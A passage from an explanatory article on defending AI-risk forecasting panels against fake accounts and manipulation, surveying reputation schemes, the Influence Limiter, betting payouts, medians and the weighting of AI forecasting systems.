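If 90% of accounts are fake, the fakes hold at least 90% of all reputation, even if no honest assessor has ever endorsed any of them. On a panel with four genuine members, 36 fake accounts are enough to make up that 90%.

### Why a scheme needs a fixed viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that every symmetric scheme has this kind of weakness. A scheme is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on which account is which. (A scheme that gives everyone the same score is exempt, but useless.)

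In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose the organiser pre-trusts nobody in particular. D opens accounts A′, B′, C′ and D′, which endorse one another exactly as the originals do. Since the scheme ignores names, it has to give A′ the same reputation as the auditor, so D controls an account that ties for the highest reputation on the panel. Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which one extra account is enough to defeat any symmetric scheme in some network.

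To distinguish A from A′, the scheme must start from at least one specific user. EigenTrust does, though Hoffman and colleagues classify it as asymmetric, while Traupman calls it symmetric because the pre-trusted set is the same for every user. The copying attack fails against EigenTrust because no trust flows into the copied network. But D still gained from a second account, so a fixed starting point is necessary but not sufficient.

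A scheme based on maximum flow does better. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose width is the share of trust it carries, and an assessor's reputation is the largest flow the pipes can carry from the auditor to them. The engineer and the reviewer get 0.5 each. D gets 0.1, the width of the pipe from C. Endorsements between D and its fakes can't widen that pipe, so D's own score stays at 0.1 however many accounts it opens.

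This makes maximum flow value-sybilproof, meaning that an attacker's accounts can't score higher than the attacker would have alone. A scheme is rank-sybilproof if those accounts can't overtake anyone who was ahead of the attacker. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) states that maximum flow has both properties, but Loiseau says that it is only value-sybilproof. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose a newcomer has a score of 0.15, with a flow of 0.1 through D and 0.05 through the reviewer. If D withdraws its endorsement, the newcomer drops to 0.05 and D overtakes them with an unchanged score of 0.1. PathRank, which ranks accounts by the shortest chain of endorsements from the starting point, has both properties. D can't overtake anyone this way, because an account whose shortest chain runs through D is already ranked below D. But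 PathRank ignores all endorsements outside that chain.

Neither property is enough for a panel that pools forecasts. Under maximum flow, each fake that D endorses can also receive 0.1. Ignoring the auditor, D starts with 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9% of the weight. If it adds nine fakes, the ten accounts hold 1.0 out of 2.0, or half the weight, although no single account scores higher than D did before. Under EigenTrust, by contrast, D can raise its own score, but extra accounts don't increase the group's total, which is what matters in a pool. An organiser who prefers maximum flow could compute a single flow to all accounts, so that all those relying on the engineer's endorsement share the same 0.1.

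### How much trust one endorser can pass on

In file sharing, people earn credit by uploading files for others and use it to download. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied schemes that track this credit. They point out that fakes are more dangerous there than in a search engine. A website's owner cares only about that site's ranking, but a file sharer can download through any fake account that has credit. A weighted panel of forecasters is like file sharing because every fake account with weight moves the pooled estimate. The panel may be even more exposed, since downloading uses up credit but forecasting doesn't use up weight.

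Seuken and Parkes argued that an attacker can obtain unlimited work for free from any scheme that meets four conditions: accounts without any dealings don't affect other people's scores, scores don't depend on account names, nobody gains by misreporting their dealings, and a single good report from someone trusted can raise a stranger's score. The proof compares a real stranger, who earns credit when a trusted account truthfully reports the stranger's work for it, with a fake stranger, whom the trusted account invents and describes in an identical report. The scheme receives the same information in both cases, so the fake stranger gets the same credit.

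Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in this result. The attacker must first do real work to become trusted, and once that work is counted, the four conditions no longer guarantee an unlimited return. The original authors agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues restored the result by adding a condition that endorsing another account doesn't lower the scores of the accounts already endorsed. A fixed amount of real work can then support any number of fake accounts.

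They also proved that an attacker's gain stays in proportion to the real work if the scheme meets several conditions, two of which do most to stop large numbers of fakes. All the accounts that one endorser introduces must share roughly what a single account would have received, and the trust passed down a long chain of endorsements must add up to a finite amount. Schemes based on random walks, such as PageRank, typically meet both conditions. However, honest newcomers get less trust if the person who introduced them also introduced others.

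Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a definition that counts the attacker's initial work. If a trusted account can pass its full trust to any number of others, and nobody gains by misreporting, no design can prevent unlimited gains from fake accounts. If the scheme guarantees only that a trusted account can pass trust to one other account, a designer can prevent unlimited gains but not small ones. Their example does this by lowering someone's trust in your recommendations whenever they do work for a stranger because of one. That trust recovers only when you do real work for them.

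Seuken and Parkes contrast this with credit networks, in which people who vouch for a stranger must pay if the stranger doesn't. Vouching for your own fake account gains you nothing, because you would have to pay its debts. A panel organiser could similarly have endorsers give newcomers part of their own weight. If the engineer has 20% of the weight and gives 5 points to a newcomer, the engineer keeps 15%. A company that endorses its own fakes would only divide up weight it already has. But honest assessors would also lose influence by recommending a talented newcomer, so they might recommend very few.

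### Limiting what fakes can gain

If an organiser expects only a few fakes, Seuken and Parkes offer a simpler defence in the 2011 paper. The organiser recalculates an account's score with every set of up to K accounts left out, and keeps the lowest result. If an attacker has K fakes or fewer, one of those calculations leaves out all the fakes, so they can't raise the attacker's score. On a panel of 40 with K = 3, this means 10,701 calculations per score, which a computer can easily do. However, with K = 1 the AI model in the example would have no reputation, because its only endorsement comes from the engineer. Nor would an honest newcomer whom only one person knows.

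*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. This per-user limit is most useful when it is hard for one person to create several accounts.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that attackers will create fakes and try to limit what they gain, however many there are. They adjust existing schemes in three main ways:

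- Transitivity decay ends each chain of endorsements with a fixed probability at every step, so trust fades with distance from the starting point. EigenTrust's constant a does much the same.
- Connectivity decay penalises accounts that the starting point can reach only through one other account. All trust in D and E comes through the engineer, so a 50% penalty would halve the pair's 0.082.
- Epoch decay reduces the weight of old endorsements.

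They tested these on three years of forum activity by 2,057 users at MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a digital currency. Likes and replies served as endorsements. The simulated attacker was one of the ten most reputable users, which made the test demanding because the scheme also used the top ten as its starting point. Transitivity and connectivity decay both limited the attacker's gain, but connectivity decay changed the other scores less.

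Epoch decay, which gives recent endorsements more weight, increased the attacker's gain because an attacker can keep adding new accounts and benefit each time. Decay can correct an undeserved early lead, as in the example of the two equally good reviewers, but on an open panel it may help fake accounts more than it helps neglected reviewers.

The experiment does not show whether the adjusted scores identify valuable contributors well. Nasrulin and colleagues measured the harm from decay by how far it moved scores from their original values, which nobody had shown to be right.

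They also conjecture that a reputation scheme can have at most two of three properties: it works for any kind of contribution, it needs no trusted party, and it resists sybils. File-sharing networks and digital currencies try hard to avoid trusted parties. A regulator's panel on AI risk already has one, so the second property is the easiest for it to give up, though it then has to decide whom to trust.

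### Whoever picks the pre-trusted set

In the four-assessor network, the regulator could have pre-trusted someone other than the auditor. The table shows the pooled forecast for each choice, with the endorsements and individual forecasts unchanged:

| Pre-trusted assessor | Own forecast | Pool with a = 0.2 | Pool with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 8% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Reviewer | 30% | 15.2% | 20.3% |
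| Engineer | 2% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| AI model | 5% | 10.2% | 7.8% |

With a = 0.2, the regulator would allow the release only if it had pre-trusted the company's engineer. A company that wanted a favourable estimate would do better to influence whom the regulator pre-trusts than to open fake accounts.

Raising a to 0.5 cuts the multiplier on trust flowing into a closed group from 4 to 1, so it is a good defence against fake accounts. But it also widens the range of pooled forecasts from about 6 percentage points to 14. Raising a makes the scheme rely less on endorsements, which attackers can manipulate, and more on whoever picked the pre-trusted set.

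Pre-trusted assessors can also abuse their position. In Traupman's simulations, attackers in the pre-trusted set could create disposable accounts with nine times the reputation of those created by other attackers, while losing only about 5% of their own reputation. On a panel, such an assessor could publish a misleading estimate through a fake account, then abandon the account when the error was discovered.

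Pre-trusting several parties with different interests reduces the dependence on any one of them. If the regulator pre-trusts all four assessors equally, the pooled estimate with a = 0.2 is 11.5%, the average of the four results. But by the formula for closed groups, an interest group that controls one of four equally pre-trusted assessors can get at least 25% of the total reputation, even if no outsider endorses it.

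### Vetted panels and identity checks

An organiser who knows everyone on the panel can avoid most sybils. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate them, and the one researchers suggest most often. The certifier must ensure that each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and must find and cancel lost or stolen identities. An organiser can do this cheaply for a panel of 20, but it is expensive for a website with a million users. The organisers of a survey of hundreds of experts, like Saeri and colleagues', could probably verify most participants through their employers.

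What counts as one identity is less clear for an AI system, since a company can run many copies of a model under different names. Informal notes on Cheng and Friedman's paper apply the theorem to software in which several AI agents work together. They recommend that each agent keep its own view of whom to trust, instead of sharing one global score, and rely on credentials and commitments before reputation. This advice is sensible where new accounts are very easy to create, but it doesn't settle whom each agent should trust at the start.

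Identity checks can establish that two accounts belong to different people, but not that those people are independent. Suppose the engineer and a real colleague join the panel under their own names and endorse only each other, while the auditor still gives half of its endorsement to the engineer. The inflow rule applies to them as it does to fake accounts, and together they end up with 59% of the total reputation, up from the engineer's 22% before. If both forecast 2%, the pooled forecast falls from 11.4% to 7.1%.

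Colleagues who endorse each other's work may be sincere. People know their own team's work best and have often helped choose its methods, so they naturally rate it highly. An organiser therefore can't treat these endorsements as evidence of cheating, but should still limit their effect.

The organiser could ignore endorsements between people with the same employer, which would bring the engineer back to about 22%, but two companies could get around this by endorsing each other's staff. Capping each employer's total weight would work even then, as long as everyone declares who pays them. People who have just left a company, or consult for it through another firm, would need a separate rule.

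Schools of thought are harder to handle, because nobody keeps a list of their members. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's final median estimate of existential risk from AI was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Suppose each camp formed half of a panel and gave 90% of its endorsements to its own members. With a = 0.2 and a pre-trusted set drawn entirely from one camp, that camp's share x of the total reputation would satisfy

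x = 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × (1 − x)) + 0.2

which gives x = 78%. If everyone forecast their own camp's median, the pool would be 15.6% with worried people in the pre-trusted set and 4.5% with sceptics. Every account would be genuine and every endorsement could be honest.

If the organiser pre-trusted equal numbers from both camps, each camp would hold half of the reputation and the pooled estimate would be 10.1%, the same as with equal weights. The endorsements would therefore affect who counts most within each camp but wouldn't help determine which camp is right.

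## Letting influence grow only with proven accuracy

EigenTrust limits what fake accounts can gain, but it doesn't use the accuracy of their forecasts. Many schemes that weight forecasters by accuracy give a new account some weight in the pool before it has shown any accuracy. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a scheme that starts every account with almost no influence and raises it only when the account's reports make the pool more accurate.

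They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether someone will like a film or article. Sellers have a reason to rig such ratings, and by 2007 people could pay for votes on the news site Digg.

### How the Influence Limiter works

Assessors report in turn, and the organiser records how far each report moves the pooled estimate. When the question resolves, the organiser checks whether each report moved the estimate closer to the outcome.

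Every assessor has an allowance R, which starts at c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the organiser wants to guard against, and c is the total harm the organiser will accept from all of them, measured in Brier score. Suppose the pool stands at p when an assessor reports, and would move to q if the report counted in full. The Influence Limiter moves it only part of the way:

new pool = (1 − β) × p + β × q, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller

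Once the outcome is known, the allowance changes too:

new R = R + β × (Brier score of p − Brier score of q)

In a recommender system, q is what the site's usual algorithm predicts after adding the new rating. On a panel, q could come from any pooling rule, or it could be the assessor's own forecast, as in a prediction market. The examples here use the assessor's own forecast.

Suppose the pool gives a 40% chance that an outside team will get past a model's bioweapon filters within 100 hours. The engineer has an allowance of 0.2 and says 10%, so the pool moves a fifth of the way, to 34%. If the team fails, moving all the way to 10% would have improved the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.01, so the engineer's allowance rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, to 0.23. If the team succeeds, moving all the way would have worsened the score from 0.36 to 0.81, so the allowance falls by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, to 0.11.

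As with the truthful weights described earlier, reporting honestly maximizes an assessor's expected allowance after the next question. An assessor who repeats the pool's current forecast does not change it and gains no allowance.

### Why a thousand fakes can do little harm

An attacker with up to n fake accounts can do at most c total harm across all questions, however the accounts coordinate. The proof has two steps.

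An allowance never falls below zero, because one question can worsen the score by at most 1 and β is never larger than R. An account therefore can't lose more in total than it has earned plus the c/n it started with.

The rule also deducts at least as much from an account as the harm the account does. Squared error is convex, so moving the pool a fifth of the way towards a bad forecast does at most a fifth of the harm of moving it all the way. When the team got past the filters, the engineer's report worsened the pool's score by 0.0756, and the rule deducted 0.09 from the engineer. Each account's net harm is therefore at most c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c.

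The guarantee counts only the immediate effect of each report. An attacker may also be able to predict how a false rating will distort the site's later predictions, and Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 summary of their work, that their bound doesn't cover this. Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, developed a successor that allows for such attacks. But they proved their full guarantee only for a setting where the organiser learns the true probability after each question, not just the outcome, and nobody learns that probability for a cyberattack.

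### What honest newcomers lose

The organiser can't tell an honest newcomer from a fake, so both start with the same allowance. With c = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.0001. (For scale, moving one forecast from 0% to 32% for an event that doesn't happen does harm of about 0.1.)

Suppose each of a newcomer's reports would improve the pool's Brier score by 0.05 at full influence. As long as R is below 1, β equals R, so each question multiplies the allowance by 1.05. Reaching full influence takes

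ln(1/0.0001) / ln(1.05) = 9.21/0.0488, or about 189 questions

If the organiser wants to guard against a million fakes instead of a thousand, it takes about 330. The wait grows slowly with the number of fakes because the allowance compounds.

Over those 189 questions, the newcomer could have improved the pool's total score by about 9.4. The pool improves by only about 1, so the organiser gives up about 8.4. The total loss is about the same with a less skilled newcomer. If each report is worth 0.01, the wait is about five times as long, but the organiser gives up about a fifth as much per question. Resnick and Sami proved that the total loss from any honest assessor is at most of order log(n/c).

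The figure of 189 questions is based on the same improvement every time, but even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong. Suppose the true probability is always 72%, the newcomer forecasts 72%, and the pool's forecast is 50%. The newcomer's average improvement is still about 0.05, with gains of 0.17 when the event happens and losses of 0.27 when it doesn't. A loss reduces compound growth more than an equal gain increases it, so full influence takes about 335 questions on average, and luck could easily shift that by 140 either way. The appendix to the 2007 paper proves that, for the Brier score, the average growth in the logarithm of R is at least half the average improvement, so the average wait here is at most roughly 370 questions.

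With c = 0.1, the approximate number of questions before a newcomer has full influence is:

| Fakes to guard against | Starting allowance | Steady improvement of 0.05 | Pool says 50%, truth is 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 47 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 189 | 335 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 330 | 587 |

Newcomers gain influence much more slowly when they forecast rare disasters. If the pooled forecast is 5% each time and a newcomer correctly forecasts 2%, the newcomer needs nearly 11,000 questions to reach full influence with n = 1,000.

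### Why no scheme can avoid this loss

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that no cleverer rule can recognise honest newcomers fundamentally sooner. Any scheme that limits the total harm from n fake accounts to c must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each honest assessor.

Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. Suppose an honest assessor is right every time, while 1,000 fakes toss coins for their answers. After T questions, the expected number of fakes with a perfect record is 1,000/2ᵀ, which first falls below 0.1 at T = 14. Before then, a scheme that trusts perfect records risks trusting a lucky fake. Real assessors make mistakes, so telling them apart from guessers takes longer. The Influence Limiter is also slower, taking 42 questions even for the perfect assessor if the pool's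 forecast is 50% each time. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a constant factor separates the loss they proved unavoidable from the loss under their rule.

The unavoidable loss keeps growing as n grows. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a scheme can guarantee limited harm only by ignoring every honest report.

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, describes a defence that seems to escape this, since it tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time. However, the number of bad recommendations can grow with the logarithm of the number of fakes voting on any one item, and the scheme uses computational puzzles to limit how many fakes can do so. In tests on a year of data from Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad, with up to 10 billion fake voters per story and an average of 1,239 honest ones.

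That result is impressive, but Digg readers have an easier problem than a risk panel. They need only one good story out of many, so the system can choose stories backed by voters who have helped them before. A panel has to answer the question it is given, even if nobody with a good record knows much about the subject.

An organiser who uses the Influence Limiter therefore needs some limit on the number of fakes, but a rough one is enough. Underestimating it tenfold and then correcting the error adds only about 47 questions to the wait. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) describes a way to get such a limit by making every account keep proving that it has spent computing power. If an attacker has P processors and each can support m accounts, at most P × m of the fakes can be active at once. With N honest accounts active and equal weights, the attacker's share of the weight is at most

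Pm / (N + Pm)

If a panel has 1,000 active fake accounts and 20 honest members, the fakes make up 98% of it, so the charge alone wouldn't protect a simple average. It could work well combined with the Influence Limiter.

### Fakes under exponential weights

With exponential weights, the guaranteed limit on total error also grows only logarithmically with the number of fakes. The pool's total Brier score can exceed the best assessor's by at most 2 ln N, where N is the number of assessors. That limit is 2.2 for the three genuine panelists, 13.8 with 1,000 fakes added, and 27.6 with a million. Over thousands of questions, even an excess of 27.6 would be small.

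With equal starting weights, 1,000 fakes would hold 99.7% of the weight on the first question. If they all answered 50% every time and the engineer kept a mean score of 0.10, the engineer would need about 92 questions to match their combined weight. If they copied the engineer's forecasts instead, the engineer's weight would never catch up with theirs, and they could control the pooled forecast on any question they chose. Under the Influence Limiter, by contrast, once the engineer has full influence, a fake gains nothing by repeating the engineer's forecast immediately afterwards.

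Smaller starting weights help. Suppose the organiser gives 90% of the initial weight to a default forecast, such as a historical base rate, and reserves 0.01% for each of up to 1,000 newcomers. The proof of the 2 ln N bound still works if 1/N is replaced by the actual starting weight. The pool's total score can then exceed the default's by at most

2 ln(1/0.9) = 0.21

and the best newcomer's by at most

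2 ln(1/0.0001) = 18.4

The second allowance is 2 ln(n/c), with c = 0.1 and n = 1,000, so the burden on honest newcomers again grows logarithmically with n. Van Roy and Yan found a similar formula for some recommender algorithms. If a share r of the data is fake, the average distortion is at most ln(1/(1 − r)) divided by the number of items the user has rated.

The allowance of 0.21, though small, limits the pool's loss only relative to the default forecast, so fakes can still undo improvements that honest assessors have since made. Suppose 999 fakes copy one excellent newcomer until the group holds nearly all the weight. The fakes can then undo much of the newcomer's improvement before the pool's total score becomes noticeably worse than the default's. The Influence Limiter compares each report with the pool's forecast just before it, so fakes lose reputation for that harm.

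### Betting schemes that make extra accounts pointless

The betting scheme described earlier is another defence against fakes. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, give its payout rule. With the Brier score, each person receives

stake × (1 + average Brier score − own Brier score)

The average counts each person in proportion to their stake. Suppose the engineer, the AI model and the reviewer each bet $100 on their forecasts, which put the chance of an attack at 2%, 5% and 30% respectively. If no attack happens, the engineer gets back $103.06, the AI model $102.85 and the reviewer $94.10. If an attack does happen, they get $82.39, $88.18 and $129.43. In both cases the payouts add up to the $300 they staked, apart from rounding, so the organiser pays nothing.

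Splitting the $100 between two accounts with the same forecast would still pay the engineer $103.06 in total. Giving the accounts different forecasts wouldn't help either, because squared error is convex, so one account that reports the average of those forecasts does at least as well whatever happens.

Lambert and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, every scheme with five properties has essentially this form. Such a scheme pays out exactly what people stake, ignores their names, rewards honesty, gives nothing extra for using several accounts, and never lets an increase in one person's expected payout raise anyone else's. An organiser who wants all five properties can choose the score but little else about the design.

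Sybilproof payouts don't make a pool safe, though, because the payout rule doesn't determine how much each forecast counts. If the organiser weights forecasts by stake, a company needs to stake only another $87.50 on a forecast of 2% to bring the pool from 12.3% down to the regulator's 10% limit. It can't lose more than it stakes, which is trivial beside a release worth millions. If the organiser responds by limiting each account to $100, the company has a reason to open more accounts.

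The financial penalty for a bad forecast is also small. Nobody can win more than their stake, and anyone who forecasts something other than 0% or 100% always gets part of their stake back. Chen and colleagues point out that copiers can make a sure profit, so the most accurate participants don't always earn the most.

### Influence that no outcome can take away

The Influence Limiter's first problem on an AI risk panel is that newcomers gain influence slowly. If each resolved question raised a newcomer's allowance by about 5%, an allowance that started at 0.0001 would reach only about 0.00027 after 20 questions, and the newcomer could barely move the pool. Christiano notes that guarantees like the Influence Limiter's apply only where a decision-maker gets useful feedback on the same source across many decisions. Christiano's own protocol doesn't need that feedback, but the harm it allows grows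 in proportion to the number of malicious users rather than to the logarithm of that number.

Verifying identities shortens the wait for full influence. If the organiser knows who everyone is and wants to guard against one dishonest member, a newcomer can start at 0.1 and reach it in about 47 questions, which is still more than the panel's 20.

The more serious problem is that all these schemes measure harm only on questions that resolve. On those questions, the Influence Limiter works well against a patient liar, who must first do nearly as much good as the harm that follows. But suppose the engineer has earned full influence and then understates the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. No outcome arrives in time to reduce the engineer's allowance, so the engineer can keep doing this on similar questions. Exponential weights wouldn't change either, and a betting scheme would eventually have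 to return the stakes.

Even questions that resolve may take months, and delays weaken the guarantee. Kutty and Sami's model, for example, handles one question at a time and updates each person's influence before the next. If an assessor with an allowance of 0.2 could use all of it on each of ten open questions at once, the total harm could reach 2.

The organiser can prevent this by making assessors divide their allowance among all open questions and returning each part only when its question resolves. An assessor with an allowance of 1 could then control the forecast on one question that never resolves, but not on dozens. But honest assessors would also use up their influence on questions that never resolve, which are the ones where the panel most needs their judgement.

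An organiser could count harm on a question about a billion-dollar attack 1,000 times over to reflect its higher stakes. An assessor would then need an allowance of 1,000 to have full influence on that question. Allowances stop compounding once they reach 1, so from there an assessor whose reports are each worth 0.05 would need about 20,000 more questions to reach 1,000. This protects strongly against liars, but in practice it would prevent anyone from having much influence on that question.

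These calculations also assume that the organiser learns the true outcomes. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) studies a setting where some people who report results are dishonest and can make bad experts look better than good ones. Christiano's algorithms limit the extra error this causes for honest users, and the limit per decision becomes small once each user has made many decisions. An AI company that counts its own safety incidents can similarly affect the records of everyone who forecast the count. But if only that company reports the count, the organiser has no honest users' reports to learn from, so an independent party should settle such questions.

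### Capping influence on a single question

The simplest way to limit harm is to cap each assessor's influence on an unresolved question, regardless of their record. In the patient liar example, the engineer held 55% of the weight and could lower the pooled estimate from 11.9% to 6.4% by lying. With a cap of one third, the three panelists would have equal weights, and the same lie would lower the estimate from 15.7% to 12.3%, which is still above the regulator's limit.

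On such a small panel, this cap effectively ignores track records. A larger panel makes it possible to reward accuracy while limiting each member's influence. With 20 members and a cap of 10%, a good forecaster can have twice an equal share, and lying by ten percentage points moves the pooled estimate by at most one.

Resnick and Sami compare their scheme with a fixed cap on influence proposed for voting systems. They prefer limits that grow with accuracy, because a fixed cap always excludes some of what good assessors know. That is a good argument for recommender systems, where users soon find out whether they like a film. A fixed cap is more attractive for AI risk because it works even if nobody ever learns the outcome. The organiser could use both, letting influence grow with accuracy up to a fixed cap.

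However, a cap on each account's influence works only if the organiser knows who controls the accounts. Suppose no account may move the pooled forecast more than a fifth of the way towards its own. If one person controls five accounts that have each earned that much influence, they can enter the same forecast from each in turn and move the pool 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the way towards it.

### When a median helps

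A median limits the effect of extreme forecasts without needing track records, but it works better against exaggerated estimates than understated ones. Suppose nine assessors honestly say 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 14%, 18%, 25% and 30%. The median is 12% and the mean is 13.4%. If the last assessor says 95% instead of 30%, the mean rises to 20.7% and the median doesn't change. But if the assessor who believes 14% says 2%, the median drops to 8%, below the regulator's limit, while the mean falls only to 12.1%.

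The mean limits the effect of low forecasts because a probability can't go below zero. In a linear pool, an assessor can lower the result by at most their weight times their honest forecast, which here is 14%/9, or about 1.6 percentage points. An organiser who mainly fears that a company will understate risks may therefore do better with a linear pool and capped weights than with a median. A logarithmic pool would be the worst choice because it is sensitive to very low forecasts.

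If exaggeration is the greater worry, the organiser could use a weighted median, the forecast with half the weight on either side. This fails if anyone holds more than half the weight. The engineer, with 55%, would determine the weighted median whatever the others forecast.

Extra accounts can shift a median too, even if nobody is dishonest. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated many reports drawn from a single body of evidence and found that pools treating the reports as independent rapidly got worse as the number of reports grew. An unweighted median also counts each report separately.

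### Separate records by subject

The organiser can also keep a separate influence allowance for each subject, so that accuracy on benchmark questions doesn't give an assessor more influence over bioweapons estimates. This suits specialists, whose skill in one field may not carry over to another. But with five subjects, a newcomer who needs 189 questions for full influence in one would need about 945 for all of them.

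Carrying over a small part of an allowance saves a lot of time because allowances compound. An assessor with an allowance of 1 in cybersecurity who moves 0.01 of it to bioweapons needs about 94 questions there instead of 189. If the organiser deducts the 0.01 from the cybersecurity allowance, the limit on total harm still holds.

No questions about catastrophes have resolved. If each subject had a strictly separate record, every assessor would keep the starting allowance of 0.0001 on catastrophes forever, and the pool would stay close to the organiser's initial forecast. To give anyone's judgement more weight, the organiser has to let assessors bring in influence from other subjects, but a manipulator can also earn influence by forecasting accurately on those subjects and then lie about catastrophes.

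## Weighting assessments written by AI systems

An AI system can build in days a track record that would take a person years. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, gives a new system a provisional ranking once at least 225 of its forecasts have resolved. That typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By the earlier calculation, 225 independent questions are just enough for a gap of 0.02 in mean Brier score to reach two standard errors.

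Computer templates generate the questions from a few sources, such as share prices and economic statistics, so the questions aren't fully independent, and one market fall can settle many at once. Still, AI systems largely avoid the shortage of resolved questions that makes human records so noisy. The new difficulties are that anyone can copy an AI system at almost no cost and that the copies make the same mistakes.

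### How well AI systems forecast now

In July 2026, the best system on ForecastBench came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model turn their reasoning into a final probability. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed between them would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

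The superforecasters' answers still date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute says the comparison becomes less reliable as those answers age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. It adds that nobody has checked whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or just combine market prices. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company, so it has an interest in raising these objections. But the second matters a great deal for weighting, because a system that repeats the market price earns an excellent score and adds nothing to a panel that already has the price.

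Metaculus runs a tournament in which professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each yes/no question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave the actual outcome / probability the professionals gave it)

so zero means a tie. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots averaged −0.26 against ten professionals, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. A year earlier, the equivalent team had scored −20.03. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −0.26 means that the bots gave it 69.8%. A difference this small is well within luck (p = 0.935). As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

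Results in other contests look similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

An AI system's general forecasting record may be a less reliable guide on AI progress than on other subjects. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and by Todd's account it seems to have done so in September. An organiser who weights AI systems by their general record could therefore give them too much influence on forecasts of AI progress.

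### Ten bots against 274

The summer tournament also tested selection by track record. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to giving 62% to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%. Using only ten selected bots removed nearly all of that gap.

In the spring round, Metaculus ranked the bots on 227 questions that the professionals never saw, then compared the top ten with the professionals on 99 others (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The comparison would prove little if Metaculus had used the same questions for both steps, since some bots would have made the top ten by luck. Metaculus has kept the two sets of questions separate since early 2025, so it presumably chose the summer team the same way.

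The bots vary far more in quality than a panel of invited experts. In spring, Metaculus ran 65 of them itself, using the same prompt on different language models, some of them weak. Selecting bots by track record mostly removed poor forecasters, and the scores were too uncertain to rank the good ones. The top ten in spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 on a scale that compares each bot with the others, but the uncertainty interval around each score was about 8.5 points wide. With differences this small relative to the uncertainty, it is hard to improve on equal weights within the top group, which Metaculus in effect uses by taking the median.

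### What a model adds to the forecasts already there

A bot's own score doesn't show how much weight it deserves beside an existing forecast. Suppose the panel has a market price m and a model's forecast f, and moves a fraction w of the way from one to the other. If the outcome is o, the Brier score improves by

2w(f − m)(o − m) − w²(f − m)²

Averaged over many questions, this is largest when

w = average of (f − m)(o − m) / average of (f − m)²

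Suppose the market always says 10%, the model always says 20%, and the events happen 12% of the time. The model is much less accurate than the market, but the best w is (0.10 × 0.02)/0.10² = 0.2, so the model should still get a fifth of the weight. If the model copies the market, the choice of w makes no difference because f always equals m.

*Competence-Gated Pooling of Language Models and Priors for Event Forecasting* (Ji, 2026) builds a weighting rule on this idea. The rule uses resolved questions to estimate how much a model adds in each subject, and where the evidence is thin it moves the weight for that subject toward an overall one. On 2,357 questions with five language models, it lowered the mean Brier score from 0.0771 for the main outside forecast to 0.0732. On ForecastBench's market questions, it brought no significant gain and mostly followed the market forecast. This fits Good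 Judgment's suspicion, though the models tested were not those at the top of the ranking. Ji also tested whether models' stated confidence could replace a track record, but in four models from one family it did not reliably indicate when the model would beat the outside forecast.

### A thousand copies of one assessor

Suppose the company enters its AI model in the cyberattack panel ten times, with a different job description in each prompt, and each entry gives a 5% probability. With equal weights, the linear pool drops from 12.3% to 6.8%. With inverse-Brier weights, it ends up even lower, falling from 8.4% to 5.9%, because every copy gets the model's decent mean score of 0.15. These copies are sybils with genuine track records, so a rule that makes newcomers prove their accuracy would only delay them.

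Copies don't have to be identical to be nearly worthless. If n assessors each have error variance v, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

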